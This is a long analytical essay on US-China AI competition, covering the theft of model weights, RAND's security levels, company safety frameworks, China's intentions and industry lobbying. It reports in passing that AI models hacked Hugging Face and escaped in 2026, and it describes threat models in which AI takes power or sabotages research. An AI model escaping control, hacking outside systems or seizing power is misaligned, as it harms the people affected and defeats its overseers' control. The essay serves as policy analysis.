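On the day of a theft, the gap between the best American and Chinese models would fall to almost nothing. With a lead of 6.5 months, that is as large a loss as if every leading American developer stopped work for 6.5 months while Chinese developers carried on at full speed. The theft would not make China the permanent leader, because American companies would still have more than ten times the compute, so they could run more copies of the model and train its successor sooner.

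### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, bribe an employee or plant a device, such as a $180 USB cable that lets them control a computer remotely. Good protection against one method does not stop an attacker from using another.

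The researchers then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, not on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
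| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to the outside world, and eight layers of defence |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data, like Anthropic's limit for Claude Opus 4, relies on the weights being large. If a model takes up one terabyte and its storage system can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the model takes more than 11 days.

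RAND concluded in its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, builds on that report and sets out a first version of the requirements.

### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes the goal as protecting the weights against "most attackers".

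Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it released Opus 4. The standard already excluded theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its policy. The biological and chemical danger it had in mind required large numbers of people to get an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. The danger it saw in models that automate AI research was mostly sabotage by the models themselves. These reasons make sense for preventing those disasters, but they leave out the possibility that a rival government gets the model. Someone who worries mainly about China should therefore want more security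 than Anthropic's framework required.

Anthropic's current policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry at two thresholds. One is a model that could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own.

Even SL4 may be too low at the second threshold. Anthropic wants security there to hold against teams backed by top-tier states, but RAND expects SL4 to stop only those teams' standard operations. A model that could do the work of Anthropic's researchers would surely be a top-priority target. One commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argued that AI able to speed up research more than fivefold needs SL5 or better.

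OpenAI has linked its thresholds to protection against theft since its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the main response to a High rating for AI self-improvement in the 2025 version is security controls. So when GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement in November 2026, the framework mostly called for measures that would also make the model harder for China to steal.

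According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company encrypts its weights, monitors the systems that hold them, logs access and requires more than one person to approve it. Outside auditors also check its general information security. But this list of controls does not show which attackers they would stop.

Google DeepMind comes closer to RAND's approach. In April 2026 it raised its standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the change. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that an earlier version called for Security Level 4 once a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

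However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to fall short of the recommended security level if it decides that matching other companies' security for similar models is good enough, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception would let every developer settle for the same weak security.

### California's disclosure rule

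California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Scott Alexander, who quotes this passage on Astral Codex Ten, calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force. He argues that rules meant to stop a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also stop Chinese spies from hacking their way in.

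The law is a counterexample to the claim that safety rules only help China. But it requires companies to describe their security and sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by honestly describing mediocre protection.

### How much protection there is

Outsiders know little about how well the companies protect their weights. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker noted that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines. The speaker could only estimate the companies' security levels because the companies do not publish them. Anthropic reasonably omits some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but this means outsiders cannot tell whether the omitted details would show strong or weak defences.

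The companies' own incidents are the best evidence of weaknesses in their security. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). During the September pause, OpenAI's AI agents found flaws that could have let a model escape. Some of those flaws might also have let a thief in, so the pause probably improved OpenAI's protection against espionage too.

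RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks became public, but a government that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

Public records are a poor guide to how often spies succeed. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learns of the great majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. Even companies with large security teams, including Google and Microsoft, have lost secrets. Spies are also already interested in AI companies' tools. Anthropic has seen "coordinated, sophisticated" attempts to use its models for espionage, though using a model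 is different from stealing its weights.

### Does security slow researchers down?

Securing the weights makes research harder, because researchers need to work with them. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that a company could not protect its weights if more than a few dozen people had access to them, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would interfere with legitimate work. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it.

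In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but it built small prototypes of its working environment under extreme security and ran ordinary jobs in them to see how much productivity it would lose. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had put little work into the physical security in the original plan. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company had also postponed part of this project by four and a half months so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements.

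Whether a security measure is worth the delay it causes depends on how much it lowers the risk of theft. Suppose a theft would wipe out a 6.5-month lead, and that Chinese developers keep working at full speed. A measure that slows all the leading American developers by 5% shortens the lead by 0.6 months in a year, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of a theft by at least nine percentage points.

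| Slowdown from security | Lead lost in a year | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 4 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 9 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 37 percentage points |

If half of Chinese progress depends on new American models, the required cuts are half as large. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how likely a theft is, but the table suggests that measures causing little slowdown are easy to justify and that only a serious threat would justify a 20% slowdown.

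### Could any of this stop a determined state?

Present protections probably could not stop China's best hackers if Beijing made stealing a particular model a top priority. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot promise how well its protections will work against future attackers. Some of RAND's experts thought that Security Level 3 (SL3) would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

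Imperfect security is still useful, because even the most capable states have limited resources. By RAND's definitions, leading countries can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. Beijing would have to use one of that handful to steal weights from a company at SL4, while a routine operation might be enough against a company at SL2. Delaying a theft by six months also helps, because the stolen model is then six months closer to being out of date.

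The objection is stronger for secrets other than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a training method can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. Limits on file transfers would not prevent that, so part of the lead remains exposed even when weights are well protected.

Security is also useless for models whose weights a company publishes, because anyone can download them. RAND leaves these models out for that reason. This matters less for the American lead because the best American models are closed.

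### Kept, strengthened or made law

Anyone who accepts the China competition argument should want to keep the security provisions of safety frameworks. The argument for dropping a safety test is that the delay gives China time to catch up, but without protection against theft, China could get the model itself.

There is also a good case for strengthening the protections on model weights, especially against insiders and states, which the frameworks tend to leave out because they focus on misuse. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broadly strengthening its internal systems is July 2027. Strengthening those systems earlier would do more for the American lead than finishing a model a few weeks sooner.

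Someone worried about China should want developers to reach SL4 in stages while they continue to train models, and to start early on the parts of SL5 that take longest. Requiring the strictest standard immediately would risk the years-long pause that Holden Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy, and that pause would shrink the American lead more than a theft would.

The case for a law requiring strong security is that a thief needs to steal from only one company. Suppose three American companies have equally good models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 20%, but if all three do so it falls to 3%. A company that pays for excellent security on its own therefore does little to protect the country, which is a reason to require it of all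 three.

A law on protecting model weights should go further than SB 53 by naming the attackers that a company must be able to resist, and it should let government inspectors check compliance confidentially. It should not prescribe a long list of controls. RAND warns that an overly rigid standard can lead a company to follow the list and neglect its own weak points. The federal government could also pay some of the cost, since it has most of the experience in defending against foreign intelligence agencies.

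## What winning would mean and whether China is racing

Chip controls, defences against copying and better security all serve to prevent a Chinese lead in AI. Premise 6 is that such a lead would be worse than the dangers restraint guards against. Supporters often treat this as obvious, but they mean different things by winning. A few months' difference matters much more under some meanings than others.

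### The case for fearing a Chinese lead

Anthropic made the case at length in its May 2026 essay on competition with China. One fear is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited their reach, and powerful AI could do much of that work. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and China exports such tools to other authoritarian governments.

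Another fear is military. Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a model's new abilities within weeks, and reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Hacking is the clearest example. With Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure while American defenders had nothing comparable.

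Anthropic expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for everyone else. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, so that China would not match a major American advance from that year until 2029 or 2030.

Amodei gave a shorter version in September, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He argued that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of their AI that American companies are carefully preventing. He thought that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

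Some of these harms depend very little on who leads. The Chinese government can watch and censor its own citizens with a model six months behind the best American one, so American restraint would hardly affect repression inside China. A lead matters much more in hacking, where the first side to find a flaw can exploit it or fix it. Drones are somewhere in between. Bauschard points out that they also need factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains, so a better model alone does not make a stronger army. But China is good at manufacturing, and a lead in models would add to that strength.

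### A decisive advantage

The most alarming meaning of winning is gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence would be far better at it than any person.

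*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains how a small lead might become decisive. If AI does most AI research, the leader keeps pulling further ahead and can use its models to design weapons that could cheaply disable a rival's forces. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Faster technological progress could also make a lead of the same length more valuable. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, ten times the ordinary speed, a lead of 6.5 months would be worth almost five and a half years of ordinary progress. That is a serious military advantage but probably not world domination. At fifty times the ordinary speed, the same lead would be worth about 27 years, which is much closer to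 what "decisive" implies.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that self-improving AI would produce a permanent lead, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity. A rival would also begin the same self-improvement a few months later. To stay ahead for good, the leader would therefore have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. China has nuclear weapons, and many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

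Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge leaks too quickly for leads to last. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1. They acknowledge that countries have for decades kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but say those leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience. America's lead in compute also depends partly on these, however, so some of its advantage in AI could last too.

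Even the belief that AI could be decisive is dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that either government might attack its rival's data centres if it thought the rival was close to AGI. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where American companies get many of their chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. The risk would rise if it became clear that one side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

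### Temporary advantages and adoption

Winning can also mean a series of temporary advantages. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage", although it also believes more compute could produce a durable lead. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* quotes Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra, who thinks superior hacking abilities for six to nine months "really matters" for national security.

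On this view, a lead of a few months matters roughly in proportion to its length. If China led for three months, its hackers would have better tools for about three months. They could steal secrets and leave hidden access that lasted much longer, but American developers could still catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that losing a race is much less frightening if the winner gains no decisive advantage, because other countries could resist together and would have time to recover.

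The country with the best model may not get the most use out of AI, either. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times China's compute, which would let it run far more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

David Sacks instead wants the world to run on "the American technology stack", according to Transformer. On this view, the winner is the country whose chips, software and models others use. A lead of a few months in capability matters least under this definition, because customers also care about price and reliability. Anthropic fears that China could win in this sense with models that are slightly worse but cheaper.

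Customers can switch models easily, as Arbel and Tokson note, but replacing a data centre is much harder. Huawei's bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government led Washington to scramble for a counteroffer, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A long delay that kept American products off the market could therefore lose America customers for years, but a few weeks of testing probably would not.

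A delay of a few months could be catastrophic only if the lead is about to become decisive. People who talk about winning the race often treat it as that urgent even when they mean competition for customers or for temporary military advantages.

### What China says it wants

China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, it is mainly about spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests that it sees AI as a technology for every industry to use rather than a weapon that would let one country win.

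Transformer's article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Matt Sheehan thinks the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a serious state effort to build AGI would need to.

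Spending supports the same conclusion. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Zhipu does not represent the whole industry, though, because Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses. Kyle Chan describes Chinese companies as racing for efficiency, adoption and integration with physical products, which he attributes partly to government policy and partly to the constraints on the industry. A company that cannot buy enough chips will spend less on them whatever its ambitions, so low spending is weak evidence about what China wants.

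There is also evidence that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and uncommitted, which is fair, but AGI does appear in the country's main planning document. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, as Amadori and colleagues note.

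Chinese statements about AGI may not mean what they would coming from American AI developers. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. They doubt that training larger language models alone will produce it.

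The Chinese government is competing. NDTV reports that Xi Jinping is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, said both countries see AI as one of the most important areas of strategic competition, if not the most important. According to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists also hope AI will help their forces catch up with and then surpass America's.

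Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, partly because neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing's AI export controls of October 2026 weaken that point, but they fall far short of the controls on nuclear weapons.

China could have a secret programme that public documents would not reveal, but claims of one need evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

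Official Chinese statements are no more reliable. China Daily, a state newspaper, responded to Amodei's September essay by rejecting the idea of a zero-sum race and calling for cooperation on shared risks. It also accused American companies of trying to hinder China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The China Daily article is good evidence of how Beijing wants foreigners to see the competition, but weaker evidence of what its officials are planning.

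On the public record, China is competing hard to make its own technology and spread its use, but there is little sign of a state-led sprint to superintelligence. This makes a deliberate Chinese attempt to dominate the world through AI less likely in the near future. China could still take the lead, because a private company could build the best model without a government programme, and Beijing could then take control of it.

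American fears about premise 4 could help make it true, because talk of a race could change what China does. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark illustrates how this could happen, but one conversation proves little.

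### If nobody controls the winner

The main objection to premise 6 is that an AI that escapes human control would be dangerous whichever country built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI systems with goals of their own take power from people.
- A person or group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
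- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI first.
- A series of disruptions weakens societies until they collapse.
- People gradually hand so much over to AI that they lose control of their institutions.

Which country wins matters most if someone uses an obedient AI to seize power, and much less for the other dangers. Racing makes several of those dangers more likely by leaving less time for precautions. Arbel and Tokson describe building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe as "collective suicide with extra steps".

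People who see China as a rival can also make this objection. Beall (2025) testified to the House of Representatives that he wanted America to beat China commercially and militarily. But he compared the superintelligence race to the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that it "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to a narrow treaty with Beijing if each side could verify the other's compliance.

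Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay is contradictory. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems would obey Beijing. The criticism is only partly fair. Amodei names both loss of control and military domination as dangers of a Chinese lead, and it is reasonable to worry about both because nobody knows which would happen.

A developer's nationality could still affect how likely an accident is. Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests, and their models usually have weaker safeguards, so a Chinese company might be more likely to lose control of a very capable model. But the best-known escapes of 2026 involved American models, which makes Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks hard to accept as it stands. The escapes don't show that Chinese companies are more careful, since their models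 are less capable and they disclose less.

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would let America spend some of its time on safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level at every stage, very little would stop either from pressing ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if Washington would spend its lead on safety and Beijing would not go to war first. They doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about controlling superintelligence. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

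These replies weaken the case for racing to superintelligence more than the case for staying ahead, because even a modest lead gives developers time to fix a dangerous model.

### Two sets of numbers

The disagreement over premise 6 can be written as an inequality. Restraint is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of an AI disaster (*r*) times the harm from that disaster (*D*) is greater than the increase in the chance of a Chinese lead (*p*) times the harm from that lead (*W*).

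The invented numbers below are for a six-month stop by all the leading American developers. In both columns, the stop makes a disaster two percentage points less likely and a Chinese lead ten points more likely. The harm from losing control of AI is set at 100.

| | A Chinese lead is temporary | A Chinese lead is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a Chinese lead (*W*) | 10 | 50 |
| Expected benefit of stopping (*r* × *D*) | 2% × 100 = 2 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
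| Expected cost of stopping (*p* × *W*) | 10% × 10 = 1 | 10% × 50 = 5 |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

The difference comes entirely from how bad one judges a Chinese lead would be. With these probabilities, the two choices are equal when *W* is 20. Someone who expects China to have better hacking tools for a few months should probably put *W* below that, while someone who expects permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party should put it far above. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, because they don't measure whether a lead would last or what Beijing would do with it.

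*W* should also measure how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one, so it should be lower for anyone who thinks an American government might abuse a decisive advantage too.

The figures so far leave out Amodei's worry that China would be more careless. Suppose a Chinese lead would make a disaster ten percentage points more likely. Since the stop raises the chance of such a lead by ten points, it would add one point of accident risk. The expected benefit in the first column would then fall from 2 to 1, the same as the cost.

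American safety research could also make Chinese AI safer. No government wants a rival's AI to escape control, so America could share what it learns with China, much as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest this as a way to make all countries' AI safer. Sharing the research would increase *r*, because the stop would then reduce the risk from Chinese models as well as American ones.

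Some officials seem to put *W* very high. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare such reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If *W* equals *D*, a six-month stop with these probabilities would have an expected loss of 10 and a benefit of only 2.

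A two-week stop would shorten the American lead by two weeks at most, so it might raise the chance of a Chinese lead by only 0.1 percentage points. If it also made a disaster 0.2 points less likely, for example because engineers found serious flaws in their defences, it would be worthwhile even for someone who thought a Chinese lead was as bad as losing control of AI.

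## Whether the companies that make the argument act on it

A company's conduct is a better guide than its warnings about China to how much it would give up to stay ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all told the US government that America must keep its lead in AI. All four also have safety frameworks, which are a handicap if the China competition argument is right. They have taken sides on bills that would turn parts of those frameworks into law, and some, or people close to them, have spent heavily on politics.

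### The campaign against SB 1047

The first major fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic dangers before release and to write safety protocols that the state could enforce. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website, stopsb1047.com. According to Transformer, the site urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

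OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. It supported the goal of developing frontier models safely, but argued that federal rules would better preserve America's advantage over countries like China. Yet the harm it described was mostly that engineers and companies might leave California, which would not reduce the American lead if they moved to another state.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies enforcing rules on national security. He also said that the bill only asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to TechYes' *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. This was a fair description of OpenAI, Anthropic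 and Google, which already had frameworks, but less so of Meta, which had not yet published one.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. Anthropic first declined to support the bill as written and proposed substantial changes. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

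### OpenAI: from voluntary testing to mandatory rules

OpenAI used the China argument much more heavily in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the company's submission (OpenAI, 2025), which is correct if the count includes the abbreviations PRC and CCP. OpenAI cited the rivalry to argue for faster permits for power lines, more government use of AI and lighter regulation.

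OpenAI gave its strongest warning about copyright. It wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on anything while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted work. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called this absurd, and pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was widely known. OpenAI's opposition to state safety laws also came earlier, since it wrote to Wiener five months before R1 came out.

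On safety, OpenAI proposed a federal programme in which companies would share information and take part in testing on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had already vetoed it. It also warned that states had proposed 781 AI bills that year, a figure that includes AI bills of every kind.

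OpenAI did not mention its safety framework in the submission, though the 2023 version was still in force. A month later it published the revised version, which included the competitor clause.

In September 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting. This was nearly a reversal of what it had asked for 18 months earlier. The Indian Express reports that the company now considered voluntary commitments insufficient on their own.

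Political money linked to OpenAI has mostly gone the other way. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that the PAC raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Sam Altman also gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund.

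Scott Alexander roughly estimates that safety tests cost a large company $25 million a year, so the super PAC's $100 million would pay for four years of tests at one such company. The donors may care about other policies too, but the size of the fund suggests that they expect regulation to cost them far more than the tests alone.

### Anthropic: chip controls and safety law together

Anthropic (2025) also wrote to the White House about American dominance and used DeepSeek as evidence, but it drew a different conclusion about safety. It reported that R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the intent was clearly malicious. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or American. It also wrote that developers like itself should have to test for critical national security risks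 if the evidence showed them.

Anthropic also proposed tighter chip controls. It wanted the government to:

- restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 to China;
- require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
- let fewer chips go to such countries without review, since orders of up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, could go through unexamined;
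- give the agency that enforces the controls more money.

In its May 2026 essay on China, Anthropic argued that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate, so a longer lead over China would make safety work easier. Three months earlier, Anthropic had itself responded to such pressure by dropping its general promise to pause, citing its competitors. But its nearest competitors are American, so chip controls on China would relieve only part of the pressure.

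Anthropic has also supported laws that bind its American rivals. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three state laws that the company backed: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These are mainly about transparency. He also proposes stricter rules, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests. Under his proposal, outside experts would test models above a certain amount of compute for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release.

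Amodei also explains his mixed feelings about SB 1047. He feared that a law written before the dangers were clear would impose pointless requirements and miss the real risks, a problem Anthropic had encountered with its own framework. Anthropic's record fits this explanation well, since it first backed disclosure and asked for binding tests after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do.

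The record also fits a less flattering explanation, which David Sacks calls regulatory capture. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so chip controls cost it little revenue and hold back its Chinese competitors. Strict testing might also benefit an established company. The compute threshold would exempt small companies, but a newcomer would have to meet the full requirements just as it approached the frontier. However, Anthropic would be among the first companies whose releases the government could block. It also promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing and job losses, so it too is spending money to shape policy.

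### Meta: open models and state laws

Meta told the White House in a March 2025 submission that open-source models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer. Meta was mainly worried that the government might restrict exports of these models. Platformer noted that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, so open release can also help China. Platformer also reported that the submission did not contain the word "safety", although Meta had published its first safety framework the month before.

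Meta has not always followed its own advice about open models. In 2026 it kept its larger model, Muse Spark, proprietary. In August it released the open-weight Glimmer models, which it had trained on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Fortune (2026). Keeping the stronger model closed was an ordinary commercial choice, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that open models are essential to beating China.

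In an essay that month, Mark Zuckerberg argued that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in training data, and that the government should lower the barriers. He also warned of "government tyranny" over AI, Citizen Digital reported in *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

Meta also funds an advocacy group that makes the argument, the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China in 2025. The group's chief executive said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. Transformer also reports that Meta has launched two super PACs, one to shape AI policy in California and another to elect state candidates who agree with the company.

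In September 2026 Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as proof that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and that Meta had delayed without asking its rivals to wait. The delay is some evidence of those incentives, but Meta delayed for reasons that matter directly to its customers. Customers put less pressure on a company to guard against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Reviewers also found that Meta had weakened its earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds.

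### Google: competition without much about China

Google made the China competition argument less than the other companies did. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), it said that America's lead was "not assured" and that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk, but it mentioned China only in a passage about patents.

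Google's requests were still much like OpenAI's. It wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models and the government to develop voluntary tests. It opposed broad disclosure requirements, arguing that they could expose trade secrets or help people get around safeguards. It also asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that President Biden's rule on worldwide chip sales disproportionately burdened American cloud companies, which include Google.

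Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, a month before Google's submission to the White House. The framework sets out protections against people misusing its models, but Google told the White House that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". These positions are compatible, because a company can think it wise to prevent misuse and still not want courts to hold it liable when its protections fail. Together they suggest that Google objected to legal obligation more than to the work of preventing misuse.

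Its political spending is also harder to tie to AI rules. Its parent company, Alphabet, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Transformer.

### Practising restraint, relaxing it and lobbying against it

People often accuse all these companies of hypocrisy, but their conduct differs in ways that matter.

Meta and OpenAI have warned that restraint would help China, and both have voluntarily held back models. This did not contradict most of their warnings, which were about laws. But it makes it harder for either company to claim that a short delay would let China win the race.

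Anthropic relaxed its framework in February 2026 and gave competition as a reason, as one would expect from a company that believed the argument. OpenAI's competitor clause follows the same reasoning. Both companies cited rivals in general, not China. A company could also cite competition to excuse a change it wanted for other reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

OpenAI asked for binding national rules while the super PAC of its president, Greg Brockman, was raising money to support an industry-friendly agenda. Brockman may disagree with his company's policy, or the super PAC may oppose only state laws and could support the national rules OpenAI wants. Its stated aim of opposing policies that would help China is vague enough to fit either explanation, so its choice of candidates would be better evidence of its position.

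### What inconsistency proves

None of this refutes the China competition argument. Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months whether or not OpenAI keeps its promises, and a Chinese lead would be just as dangerous even if every executive who warned of it were insincere.

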